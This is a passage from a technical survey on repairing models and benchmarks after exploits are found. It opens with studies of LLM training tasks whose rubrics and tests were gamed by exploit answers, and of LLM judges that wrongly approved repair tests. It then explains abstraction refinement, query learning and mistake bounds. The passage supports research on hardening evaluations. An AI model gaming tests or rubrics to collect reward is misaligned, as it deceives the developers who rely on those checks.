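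Throughout the run, Dai and colleagues also repaired newly written tasks before the model trained on them, rewriting each task and its rubric together up to twice. Across the 2,796 rewritten tasks, the average lead of a fresh exploit fell from 0.43 to 0.01. This drop overstates the effect of the repairs, because the program adopted a rewrite only if a new attack had a smaller lead than before, and some of those attacks may simply have been weaker. After the rewrites, the honest answer led on 33% of the tasks, up from 0.1%, but it reached the 0.20 margin that the researchers had set for a safe rubric on only 22%.

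Repairs sometimes targeted the wrong thing or added new weaknesses. Dai and colleagues had another language model review the exploits from all their training runs. In 17% of 12,147 cases, the supposedly honest answer was no better than the exploit, so there was nothing to repair. In the runs on legal and financial tasks, this share rose from 19% in the first half of training to 30% in the second. In another 44 cases, the exploit earned points from criteria that earlier repairs had added.

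The repairs helped even though the attacker kept succeeding. Adding the attacker to a system that already revised its tasks and rubrics raised the trained model's score on a medical benchmark from 0.506 to 0.533.

### Checking a repair by running it

In coding tasks, a repair usually means adding a test that rejects a wrong solution. Rajan counts a repair test only if it accepts the known correct solution and rejects the exploit, and runs the code to check both. Of 105 tests written by a language model that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed on the correct solution, for reasons such as a wrong import path or a check that reversed the documented behaviour.

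Asking a language model whether a test blocks an exploit was not a reliable substitute for running the test. In June 2026 Rajan reported, based on such judgements, that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired, but later withdrew the figure. In the cleanest comparison, the language model judged 7 of 8 exploitable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Discarding every test that failed on the correct solution helped, but 16 of the 42 approvals that could then be checked were still wrong, all because the test accepted both the correct solution and the exploit.

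Repairs that meet both conditions are often possible. In the data used to train one coding agent, Rajan identified 324 wrong solutions that the original tests had rewarded and obtained a valid test against 290 of them. Rajan did not attack the repaired tasks again, so these tests show only that each patch blocks the exploit it was written for.

In a smaller check on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan wrote tests against 12 wrong solutions on eight tasks and ran them on all 437 solutions to those tasks that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected the 12 and another 19 that no one has reviewed. Those 19 may also be wrong, which would mean the tests removed more than the exploits they were written for, or they may be valid solutions that differ from the known correct one.

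## Refining an abstraction until a proof succeeds

Rajan could check each repair test only against a known correct solution, because nobody had written down everything that counts as correct. Engineers who verify computer chips and software can use the design itself as the reference, because it is written down. When a design is too large to check directly, one of their main methods is a patching loop, which has been proved to end for finite systems.

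In model checking, a program searches all the states a system can reach and determines whether any run breaks a stated property, for example that two units never use the same data lines at once. A state is one complete setting of the system's memory. If a run breaks the property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. The search is hard because the number of states doubles with every extra bit of memory. A chip with 500 latches, each holding one bit, has 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, states.

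Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented a way around this in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) and again in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003). They check a much smaller version of the system, called an abstraction, and add detail only where a false alarm shows it is needed. Here the abstraction is the model, the full design is the reference, and each addition of detail is a patch.

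### The steps of the loop

An abstraction groups the system's states into blocks and treats each block as a single state. One block leads to another if any state in the first can move to any state in the second. Every run of the full system therefore has a matching run in the abstraction, but the abstraction may also allow runs that the full system does not. Such a model is called an over-approximation. If no run of the abstraction breaks the property, no run of the full system does either.

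The extra behaviour causes false alarms. A traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow form one block called "go", the abstraction can move from "go" to "go", because green leads to yellow. So the abstract light can stay in "go" forever, while the real light always turns red again. Clarke and colleagues call this kind of false alarm a spurious counterexample. If we treat the model checker as a planner whose goal is to break the property, a spurious counterexample is an exploit.

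The loop has four steps:

1. Build a coarse abstraction. Clarke and colleagues take the conditions that appear in the design's code and in the property, and put two states in the same block if every condition gives the same answer for both.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds, the full system has the property too, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the full system. Start with all the initial states in the first block, compute which states in the second block they can reach, and continue along the path. If any states remain at the end, the error is real and the loop ends.
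4. If no states remain at some point, the counterexample is spurious. Split the block where the replay got stuck and return to step 2.

An example system has eight states, starts in state 1 and cycles through states 1, 2 and 3. States 5 to 8 are errors. State 4 leads to state 5, but no other state leads to state 4, so the system is safe. The initial abstraction has two blocks, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Because state 4 leads to state 5, the checker reports that the system can go from the first block to the second. Replaying this step in the original system fails because the replay starts in state 1, which leads only to state 2.

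The new blocks must separate state 1, where the replay got stuck, from state 4, which caused the false alarm. States 2 and 3 can go on either side. If they stay with state 1, the blocks are {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. The system can't leave the first block, so one refinement completes the proof. If they stay with state 4, the next replay gets stuck in state 2 and the one after that in state 3, so the proof takes three refinements.

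Clarke and colleagues' tool uses the rule that takes three refinements here, which separates the states where the replay got stuck from all the others in the block. They prove that finding the split that adds the fewest blocks is NP-hard, meaning no fast method is known, so they use a rule that is quick to compute. They report good results with it in their experiments.

### Proof that the loop ends

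When a replay gets stuck in a block, none of the states it has reached there leads to the next block. But the abstraction has a step to the next block, so some other state in the block must lead there. The block therefore contains at least two states, and the refinement can always split it.

Each refinement adds at least one block, and there can't be more blocks than states, so a system with n states that starts with b blocks needs at most n − b refinements. With eight states in two blocks, the limit is six. After six refinements, every block would hold a single state, so the abstraction would be identical to the system and any remaining counterexample would be real.

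Splitting blocks can remove false runs but can't create any, because if one new block leads to another, the old blocks that contained them were already connected in the same way. The KernelBench loop had no similar guarantee that a patch wouldn't introduce new exploits.

A run that breaks a property such as "the light always turns red again" never ends, so the counterexample is a path that leads into a repeating loop of blocks. Clarke and colleagues show that replaying a limited number of repetitions is enough to check it. If the smallest block in the loop has three states, a run that passes through it four times must visit one of them twice, and the part between those visits is a real cycle. If no run completes four repetitions, the counterexample is spurious.

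### Why real runs stop early

For the 500-latch chip, n − b is close to 3 × 10^150, so the proof alone gives no useful bound on running time. Clarke and colleagues ran their tool on such a design, part of a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Two other leading model checkers failed to verify it. Their tool simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and found a previously unknown bug after three refinements.

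The number is small partly because a property usually depends on only part of the system. In the eight-state example, the loop never had to distinguish the four error states from each other. The starting abstraction also contains the conditions that control the design, so the loop doesn't have to discover them.

A single refinement can also split many blocks. The tool divides the variables into groups and sorts the values of each group into classes. A block is a combination of one class from each group. If there are two groups, with 10 and 20 classes, there are 200 blocks, and dividing one class of the first group in two splits 20 of them.

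The gains varied across seven smaller designs. The method was about 41 times faster than a standard simplification on the largest one, but took only about 14% less time on another. Clarke and colleagues don't give the number of refinements for these seven, so the figure of three comes from a single design.

### Infinite systems

If a system has infinitely many states, n − b sets no limit, and the loop can go on forever. The usual case is a program that works with whole numbers of any size. Tools often describe the states of such a program by a list of facts, such as "x = 0", and put two states in the same block if the same facts hold in both. Refinement adds facts to the list.

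*A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) gives a short program on which this fails. The program copies i into x and j into y, then subtracts one from both x and y until x reaches zero. The property to prove is that y ends at zero if i and j were equal at the start. It holds because x and y then remain equal throughout.

The checker first produces a false counterexample in which the program never enters the loop. Refinement traces this path backwards from the property and collects facts along the way. The next counterexample goes through the loop once, the one after that twice, and so on.

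| Passes through the loop in the counterexample | Facts that refinement adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | i = j, x = 0, y = 0, i = 0, j = 0 |
| 1 | x = 1, y = 1, i = 1, j = 1 |
| 2 | x = 2, y = 2, i = 2, j = 2 |
| n | x = n, y = n, i = n, j = n |

Each patch blocks the counterexample that prompted it, but there is always another. The facts i = j, x = 0 and x = y would have been enough for the proof, but x = y never appears in the table. On a real computer, 32-bit numbers have only about four billion values, so the loop would end in principle, though it could take billions of rounds.

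Interpolation is another way to choose facts. The tool cuts the false path and looks for a statement that follows from the steps before the cut and rules out the error after it. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, explains that these facts remove every false error path of that length, while paths of other lengths may remain. On the countdown program, interpolation can produce x = i and y = j, then x = i − 1 and y = j − 1 after one pass, then x = i − 2 after two, with the subtracted number again growing without end.

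A proof that covers any number of passes through a loop needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and that a pass preserves from any state where it holds. In Rümmer's example, a program computes the Fibonacci numbers by starting from the pair (a, b) = (0, 1) and replacing (a, b) with (b, a + b) on each pass. The value a is never negative when the program runs, but "a ≥ 0" is not a loop invariant, because (0, −1) satisfies it and becomes (−1, −1). The stronger statement "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" works as an invariant.

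### Limiting the facts a refinement may use

Jhala and McMillan address this by restricting the facts that refinement may choose from. They define a sequence of finite lists, each containing the one before it, so that every possible fact is in some list. In one version, the facts in list k can use only numbers up to k. For each false path, the tool looks for an explanation that uses only facts from the current list, and moves to the next list if there is none.

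On the countdown program, the only number in list 0 is zero, so the tool can't use x = i − 1 to explain a path and has to find a relation between the variables instead. It finds x = i, y = i, x = j and x = y, and the proof succeeds without reaching list 1.

They prove that this always works if a suitable proof exists. Suppose a finite set of facts is enough to prove the property, and all of them are in list 7. The tool can use those facts to rule out every false path, so it never moves past list 7. Every round either adds a new fact or moves to the next list. Since lists 0 to 7 are all finite, the loop ends with a proof after finitely many rounds.

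The guarantee holds only if the property follows from an invariant that combines facts about individual values with "and", "or" and "not". Jhala and McMillan give a simple program that does not meet this condition. It sets every element of an array to zero and then checks that they are all zero. The proof needs the invariant that every element up to position i is zero, and no finite set of facts about individual elements can express this for arrays of every length.

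The theorem also covers only programs that have the property. On a faulty program, no list can explain a real error path, so the procedure as written would move from list to list forever unless a separate step replays the path. The order of the search matters for finding errors. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025), which covers systems that rewrite networks of nodes and links, proves that a loop that always takes the shortest counterexample first eventually finds a real error if there is one. No method can decide for every program whether it has the property, because that would solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which Turing proved unsolvable.

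The guarantee also doesn't limit how long a proof takes to find. Jhala and McMillan wrote 13 small C programs, most of which work on arrays or strings, and gave each a property that a suitable invariant could prove. Two existing tools verified none of them. A third, Blast, verified 8, and on the other 5 the numbers it used kept growing. With the new method, Blast verified 12, each in under 30 seconds. The theorem guarantees that the method would eventually prove the last program too, but the proof needed a fact involving the number 200, which first appeared in list 200, and the tool ran out of time.

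The researchers wrote the programs to test this weakness, so the scores don't show how often ordinary programs cause it. Their prover was complete only for fractions, not for whole numbers, so the guarantee did not fully cover the tool they ran. *Relaxed Stratification* says that looking for an explanation within a fixed list is hard for many kinds of data and slows the tools down considerably. It proposes a looser restriction to reduce the slowdown.

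Rümmer describes a related algorithm, IMC, which builds up a candidate invariant and is certain to find one under two conditions. Every state that can reach an error must be able to do so within some fixed number of steps, and the sequence of candidates must eventually stop changing. Both conditions hold in finite systems and typically fail in infinite ones. Rümmer notes that IMC still tends to perform well on infinite systems in practice, though there is no theorem for predicting which runs will end.

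### Hybrid systems

Robots, cars and thermostats combine continuous change with discrete switches. A hybrid automaton describes such a system as a finite set of modes, each with its own law of motion and conditions for switching to other modes. A thermostat has a heating mode, in which the temperature rises, and an idle mode, in which it falls. Even with two modes, this system has infinitely many states, because the temperature can take any value in a range.

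For some simple classes of hybrid systems, the infinitely many states can be grouped into finitely many blocks without changing the answer to whether the system can reach an unsafe state. Timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks, are the standard example. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can always decide this question.

Recent work therefore tends to address a narrower question. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025), in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, study systems in which several components move and switch modes together, such as objects crossing a grid whose cells each have a different law of motion. In each mode, the rate of change is a linear function of the current values plus an input. Their tool considers only runs with a limited number of switches and limited time in each mode.

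Its abstraction ignores the motion and keeps only the modes and switches. The tool searches for a sequence of modes that leads to an unsafe one, then computes a region that contains every position the system could reach along that sequence. If the region doesn't touch the unsafe positions, the sequence is spurious and the search continues. The limit on switches makes the number of sequences finite, but with three possible switches from each mode, there are still about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 switches. A verdict of "safe" covers only runs within the limits.

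The replay step is also weaker than for chips. Describing the motion exactly leads to formulas with functions such as exponentials, and no algorithm can always decide whether such formulas have a solution. Kundu and colleagues therefore overestimate the region the system can reach. If that region contains no unsafe positions, the sequence is certainly spurious. If it does contain some, the danger could be real or could come only from the overestimate, and finding out requires a search for an actual unsafe run.

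*Numerical Simulation guided Lazy Abstraction Refinement for Nonlinear Hybrid Automata* replaces more complicated motion with simpler laws that allow everything the original allows. It tests each counterexample by simulating the original system numerically, and splits a mode into smaller parts if the simulation doesn't confirm the counterexample. If the simulation missed a real unsafe run, the method still wouldn't produce a false proof, because the refined system allows that run and the checker can report it again.

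Such a loop may keep approaching an answer without reaching it, like the exploit gap that halves with every patch. If the system stays at least 1 millimetre away from the unsafe region, the loop ends once refinement has cut the abstraction's margin of error below that distance. But if the system comes arbitrarily close to the region without entering it, the abstraction still overlaps the region after every refinement, and the loop never ends. If engineers require a minimum distance, the loop ends with either a proof or a warning that the system comes too close.

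### Two differences from simulators

When a planner finds a suspicious plan in a robot simulator, someone has to run the robot to see whether the plan works. For a chip, a computer can check a counterexample against the written design. This check covers all the initial states that fit the counterexample at once, whereas a robot trial tests only one starting position.

A written reference can still differ from what people build. Before running their tool, Clarke and colleagues left out three of the Fujitsu chip's units, reducing it to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu engineers then removed the data path by hand, leaving about 500 latches. The proof covers only this reduced design, so it would not reveal a mistake in the manual steps.

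The other difference is the direction of the errors. An abstraction built from blocks can raise false alarms but can't miss a danger in the reference, whereas a simulator can make both kinds of error. In the building with carpet (friction 0.6) and ice (0.1), suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second has to stop before a wall 1 metre away. On carpet it slides for about 0.34 metres after its wheels lock. On ice it would need about 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall.

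The plan passes verification in a simulator that assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6 everywhere. Checking the simulator more thoroughly doesn't help, because no run in it hits the wall, so there is no counterexample to start a refinement. An over-approximation would have to allow every coefficient from 0.1 to 0.6. It would reveal the danger on ice, but it would also raise a false alarm in a building that has only carpet. For a chip, the tool computes such a model from the design, but for a floor someone has to know the range of friction in advance.

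## Counting mistakes when a model is learned from counterexamples

The proof for refinement bounds the number of rounds by the number of states in the system, which is enormous for a chip and infinite for many programs. Learning theorists instead assume that one of a set of candidate models matches the reference, and count the wrong predictions a learner makes before finding it. A learner is any procedure that updates a model from evidence.

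*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that tries to identify an unknown set, which could be the set of safe plans. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a set. If it equals the unknown set, the reply is "yes". Otherwise the reply is "no" and a counterexample, an item that is in only one of the two sets.

Angluin gives an example from poker. The unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first hand beats the second, and the learner proposes the description "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample because it fits the description but loses. A queen-high hand against a jack-high hand is also one because it wins without fitting the description. The learner may receive either, so its method must work with any counterexample.

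The patching loop has a similar form. The current model is the proposal, running the planner and testing its plan in the reference is the query, and an exploit is a counterexample. A limit on the number of queries would therefore limit the number of rounds.

### From mistakes to queries

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) counts a learner's mistakes. The learner receives cases one at a time, predicts yes or no for each, and then finds out whether it was right. A mistake bound is a limit on the learner's total wrong predictions that holds even if an adversary picks the cases and their order.

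Littlestone showed that a learner with a mistake bound of M can identify the target with at most M + 1 equivalence queries. Between cases, the learner's predictions for every possible case together form a proposal. A counterexample is a case the learner would get wrong, so the learner takes it as its next case, makes the mistake and updates its predictions, which form the next proposal. Each counterexample causes one mistake, so there can be at most M counterexamples, and one more query confirms that the proposal is correct. Conversely, a method that needs at most Q queries can be converted into a learner that makes at most Q mistakes.

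A mistake bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. An adversary can repeat one easy case a million times and then switch to a hard one, so a mistake bound would not rule out a long stretch without new exploits, like the one before box surfing appeared in hide-and-seek.

### One true model among 1,000

Suppose engineers have 1,000 candidate models and one of them matches the reference. The halving algorithm keeps every candidate that agrees with the evidence so far and predicts whatever most of them predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, because they predicted the same thing. The number remaining after each mistake is therefore at most 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The last candidate must be the one that matches the reference, so the algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes. With N candidates, the limit is log₂ N, rounded down.

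A learner that adopts any candidate consistent with the evidence can do much worse. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and candidate i predicts that only plan i is safe. The learner adopts candidate 1, someone runs plan 1, and it fails. This rules out only candidate 1, so the learner moves on to candidate 2. If the true model is the last one it tries, it will have erred 999 times. Angluin proved that, on such a set, no method that must always propose one of the candidates can guarantee finding the true model in fewer than 999 queries.

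The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on the same 1,000 candidates. For any plan, 999 of them predict "unsafe", so the majority vote is "unsafe" for every plan. This is wrong only for the one safe plan, and seeing that plan succeed identifies the true model.

The vote has this advantage because it can propose "every plan is unsafe", which is not one of the 1,000 candidates. Developers often can't propose something outside their set of candidates. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update usually changes the parameters of a fixed design, which produces another model of the same kind. A vote can also be incoherent. If three candidates rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is not a ranking.

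The limit of 9 also depends on the true model being on the list. If it isn't, the evidence may eventually eliminate every candidate.

### Littlestone dimension

The halving algorithm makes one mistake on the 1,000 single-plan models, not nine, so the number of candidates can overstate the difficulty. The Littlestone dimension measures it exactly. An adversary can keep presenting cases and declaring each prediction wrong as long as at least one candidate agrees with all the answers it has declared. A mistake tree lays out the adversary's options, with a case at each branching point and one branch for each answer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of branching levels in the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some candidate.

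Littlestone proved that, for a finite set of candidates, the best possible learner makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case. That learner works out how deep a tree each possible answer would leave, and predicts the answer that would leave the deeper one. If it is wrong, it is left with the shallower tree. The halving algorithm doesn't always do as well. Littlestone gives an example with nine candidates in which it can make three mistakes, while the best learner makes at most two.

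A threshold on a line shows how the dimension depends on precision. Suppose a robot stops in time whenever the floor's friction coefficient is at or above some unknown value between 0 and 1. If engineers need that value only to the nearest 0.001, there are 1,000 candidates. The adversary can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time, and either answer leaves about half of the candidates.

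| Precision of the threshold | Candidates | Mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 19 |
| Exact real number | Infinitely many | No limit |

With exact real numbers, there is always another value inside the remaining range, so the adversary can always choose another case. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) contrasts this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which determines how many random examples a learner needs. Thresholds have a dimension of only 1, so they are very easy to learn from random tests, even though an adversary can force an unlimited number of mistakes.

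The mistakes become less important. A learner that always guesses the midpoint of the remaining range cuts that range at least in half with every mistake, so after ten mistakes it has located the threshold to within 0.001. A team that accepts an error of that size can stop there, just as it could if an exploit gap halved in every round.

Extra parameters add to the number of mistakes instead of multiplying it. A simulator with 20 parameters and 1,000 possible settings for each has 10^60 candidates, yet the halving algorithm would make at most 199 mistakes. Patching a 20-dimensional plan space cell by cell could take 10^20 patches, because each patch changes the predictions only for plans in one cell, while discarding a wrong parameter setting can change them for every plan.

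This saving disappears if the model can represent anything. A table with a separate verdict for each of a million plans can err a million times, because knowing one verdict doesn't help to predict another. Neural networks fall somewhere in between. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000,000 versions, so the halving algorithm would err at most 16 million times, which is finite but more trials than any robotics team could run.

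### Few mistakes, too much computation

A learner with a small mistake bound may still be unable to find the right model in a reasonable time. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990), Angluin proved that no algorithm can identify every finite automaton from equivalence queries alone in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the automaton's size and the length of the counterexamples.

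The proof uses strings of n blocks, each 2n bits long. In each block, the unknown automaton compares one bit with the bit n places later, and it accepts the string if all n comparisons match. The learner has to work out which bit the automaton compares in each block, and with n choices per block, there are n^n candidate automata.

When n is large enough, an adversary can answer any proposal of moderate size with a counterexample that rules out almost none of the candidates. If the proposed automaton rejects some string that all the candidates accept, the adversary returns that string, which rules out none of them. Otherwise, Angluin shows that the proposal must wrongly accept a string in which the two halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. At most three quarters of the choices in each block fit such a string, so returning it rules out at most (3/4)^n of the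 candidates. For n = 100, that bound is about one in three trillion.

The halving algorithm would make at most 664 mistakes on the same candidates, but no automaton of moderate size can express the majority vote. Angluin stresses that the result therefore depends on the form of the proposals.

The obstacle disappears if the learner can also make membership queries, which ask whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string. Angluin had already published a polynomial-time method that uses both kinds of query. In a patching loop, a membership query is a trial that engineers choose themselves, in addition to trials of the plans the planner selects. But *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) proves that even with both kinds of query, a learner can succeed with polynomially many only if the Littlestone dimension is also polynomial.

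### How the choice of counterexample matters

Program synthesis, in which software writes a program to meet a specification, often uses a loop of this kind. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a learner proposes a program and a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is behaviour the specification forbids. The learner then proposes a program that avoids all the counterexamples so far. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, note that such a loop ends if there are finitely many possible programs and each counterexample rules out at least one. With infinitely many programs, it may not end. They also ask whether the kind of counterexample affects what the loop can learn.

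Always returning the smallest counterexample doesn't change this, because a learner that receives an arbitrary counterexample can find the smallest one itself by checking smaller items with the verifier one at a time.

Limiting the size of counterexamples can stop a learner from finding the right answer. Jha and Seshia consider a verifier that reports only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far, modelled on the practice of simulating a system only for about as long as its known good runs. They show that such a verifier may never report anything. Suppose the allowed behaviours are the whole numbers up to some unknown limit. Every forbidden number is larger than every allowed one, so no counterexample is small enough to report. In their example the learner can still find the limit by always guessing the largest correct example so far. But if there may be no limit, correct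 examples are not enough. A learner that keeps guessing the largest number so far will be wrong forever if there is no limit, and one that eventually guesses "no limit" may be wrong with no counterexample to correct it. With unrestricted counterexamples, the learner can start by guessing "no limit", and any counterexample proves that there is one.

The choice also affects speed. In the example with 1,000 plans and one safe plan, a helpful teacher could show the learner the safe plan and finish after one example. Jha and Seshia prove that the synthesis loop needs at least as many examples as such a teacher, a number called the teaching dimension. They also prove that finishing with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard.

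Random counterexamples work almost as well here as a helpful teacher's. If the learner proposes that only plan 7 is safe, it is wrong about two plans, plan 7 and the one that is actually safe. A counterexample picked at random from those two reveals the safe plan half the time, so the learner makes about two wrong proposals on average, compared with as many as 999 in the worst case.

Braverman and colleagues extend this to any symmetric rule for picking counterexamples, meaning one that would pick the same case if the proposal and the target were swapped. For finite sets of candidates, they prove that the expected number of queries is then proportional to the Littlestone dimension, even when the learner must propose one of the candidates.

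The proof uses the fact that, when the proposal and the target disagree on a case, the two answers can't both leave candidates with the full Littlestone dimension. Otherwise, the mistake trees for the two sets of candidates could be joined under that case to form a deeper tree. When the rule is symmetric, the learner can randomize its proposals so that the true answer lowers the dimension at least half the time.

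### A planner reports only one kind of error

A planner that looks for safe plans does not follow a symmetric rule. If the model predicts that only plan 7 is safe, the planner can choose only plan 7, which fails in the trial. It never picks the plan that is really safe, because the model predicts that plan is unsafe. In this example the planner therefore behaves like the adversary that forces 999 wrong proposals.

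An attacker that looks for the largest error in either direction, as Dann and colleagues propose, fits the definition if it also breaks ties symmetrically, because the size of a disagreement is the same whichever side is the model. This is a theoretical reason to prefer it despite the extra trials it needs.

Angluin uses a separate term, subset query, for a question in which the learner proposes a set and asks whether all its items belong to the unknown set. Only items that the learner wrongly included count as counterexamples. A planner answers this kind of question when it tests whether the plans the model classifies as safe really are safe.

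The mistake bound still limits the number of rounds, because every exploit is a wrong prediction, but the loop can now end while the model is still wrong. For example, the majority vote over the 1,000 models calls every plan unsafe, so the planner has nothing to choose and the loop ends immediately, even though one plan is safe. When the model predicts scores, the loop can end without testing plans the model underrates, such as F in the six-plan example. Jha and Seshia's verifier also accepts any program that shows only allowed behaviour, so their learner receives a separate stream of correct examples to keep it from producing a useless program. The honest solver in the benchmark-hardening loop served the same purpose.

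Littlestone's Winnow algorithm shows how much a model can learn from one-sided feedback. Suppose each plan has or lacks each of 1,000 features, and a plan is unsafe if it has at least one of three hazardous features that nobody has identified. Winnow gives every feature a weight of 1 and calls a plan unsafe if the weights of its features add up to more than 500. If it calls an unsafe plan safe, it doubles the weights of that plan's features. If it calls a safe plan unsafe, it sets the weights of that plan's features to zero.

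Winnow makes at most 61 mistakes on this problem, whatever the order of the plans. Littlestone's proof also implies that in at most 29 of those mistakes, Winnow calls an unsafe plan safe. A planner finds only mistakes of this kind, so a loop that patched the model with Winnow would end within 29 patches. However, Winnow also doubles the weights of harmless features that appear in the failed plans. Without reports of false alarms, the weights never fall, and the final model may reject many safe plans.

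### Where the comparison fails

Littlestone assumes that every case has one correct answer, which never changes. If a robot's grasp succeeds in 70% of attempts, "this plan works" is neither right nor wrong. A model can predict the 70% success rate instead, but one failed grasp doesn't contradict that prediction, so no single trial is a counterexample.

The halving algorithm permanently discards a candidate after one disagreement, so a single measurement error can eliminate the true model. If each of nine counterexamples has an independent 5% chance of being a false reading, the chance that at least one is false is 37%. Running every trial five times and taking the majority result lowers this to about 1%, but requires 45 trials. Repeating trials doesn't help if the sensor makes the same error every time.

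A trial may also show that a prediction was wrong without showing the right answer. If the verdict can only be yes or no, the right answer follows. With k possible outcomes, Braverman and colleagues' limit on the expected number of queries grows by a factor of about k log k.

The theory also assumes that the reply to a query is correct, but people can miss an exploit. Krcah might have missed one if he had looked only at his jumping creatures' scores. Angluin warns that human experts may not answer equivalence queries reliably, and suggests checking a proposal on random examples instead. That gives a guarantee only for cases drawn in the same way as the examples, and a planner doesn't choose its actions that way.

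The halving algorithm must track every remaining candidate. Angluin calls an explicit list infeasible for most domains, and a list of 10^60 simulator settings wouldn't fit on any computer. Special structure sometimes makes a list unnecessary. In the example with three hazardous features, the halving algorithm would make at most 27 mistakes but have to track 166 million combinations, while Winnow needs only 1,000 weights. No comparable shortcut exists for finite automata when the learner can use only equivalence queries. Developers who retrain a neural network on its exploits don't keep a list either, and the retrained network may again get an earlier exploit wrong. In that case, mistakes don't permanently eliminate candidates, and the mistake bound doesn't apply.

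## When no available model is correct

The mistake bounds in the previous section assume that at least one candidate model matches the reference. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when this holds. If none matches, the problem is misspecified, and the halving algorithm can eliminate every candidate.

Suppose engineers describe a building's floor by a single friction coefficient and list 1,000 candidates, from 0.001 to 1.000. A robot moving at 2 metres per second has to stop within 1 metre, which takes a coefficient of at least 0.204. On carpet it stops in time, which rules out the 203 lower values. The remaining 797 candidates all predict that the robot will stop in time on ice too. It doesn't, so they are also ruled out. The algorithm has made one mistake, far below its limit of nine, but has no candidate left to predict a third trial.

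At this point, a real team would pick whichever value best fits the latest trials and carry on, and then the loop may never end.

### Three plans and a straight line

Three plans at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 have true values 0, 1 and 0. The model is a straight line. After each round, the team redraws the line through the true values of the middle plan and the newest counterexample.

| Round | Line passes through | Planner's choice | Predicted value | Actual value |
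|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 0.5 | x = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 at x = 0.5, 0 at x = 1 | x = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 0.5 | x = 1 | 2 | 0 |

Round 3 repeats round 1, so the planner alternates between the two ends forever, with an exploit gap of 2 each time. Each patch corrects the plan that prompted it but brings back the error that the previous patch removed.

The line with the smallest maximum error is flat at 0.5 and is off by 0.5 on all three plans. Any line that is off by less than 0.5 at both ends is below 0.5 there, so it is also below 0.5 in the middle and misses the middle plan by more than 0.5.

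Keeping all the data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the team fits the line to every result so far by least squares, and the planner breaks ties in favor of the ends. The planner then never tries the middle plan again. After 50 trials at each end and the one in the middle, the line is flat at 1/101. The exploit gap is only about 0.01, but the model underrates the best plan by 0.99.

Replacing the line with the quadratic 4x(1 − x) ends the loop. The quadratic equals 0, 1 and 0 at the three plans, so the planner picks the middle one and gets what the model predicted. A quadratic has three adjustable numbers, so it can match any three values. With more plans, it could fail as the line did.

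Economists have studied the same pattern in people who learn from the results of their own choices. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) credits Nyarko (1991) with showing that behaviour can cycle when the beliefs that best fit the results of each action make a different action look best. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a monopolist chooses between two prices, and the true demand curve is not among those the monopolist considers possible. Neither price is stable on its own. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges one price 35 times out of 36 and the other once, with a wrong estimate of demand that makes the two look equally profitable.

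An agent can still cycle when the class contains a correct model. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* gives an example in which the agent learns the truth every time she switches action, yet keeps switching. Several models can fit the results of her current action equally well, and the way she selects among them makes another action look better. The halving algorithm avoids this because it never returns to a candidate it has ruled out.

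### Mistakes compared with the best model

In *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009), Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz point out that the number of mistakes has no finite limit when no candidate is correct, so they instead bound the regret, which here is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best candidate. With N candidates and T cases, a learner that randomizes its predictions can keep its expected regret to at most √(½ T ln N).

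With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 cases, the learner makes at most 186 more mistakes on average than the best candidate. If the best candidate is wrong in 10% of cases, it makes 1,000 mistakes and the learner makes at most 1,186. Over a million cases, the figures are 100,000 and 101,858. The extra mistakes become a negligible share of the total, but the learner never stops making mistakes. For infinite sets of candidates, the Littlestone dimension replaces the natural logarithm of the number of candidates in the bound. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the best possible regret as proportional to the square root of the product of that dimension and the number of cases.

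The learner's guarantee weakens gradually from the realizable case to the misspecified one. Ben-David and colleagues show that if the best of N candidates makes M mistakes in total, the learner's expected mistakes are at most M + √(2M ln N) + ln N. With 1,000 candidates, that limit is about 7 when M is 0, 29 when M is 10 and 1,124 when M is 1,000.

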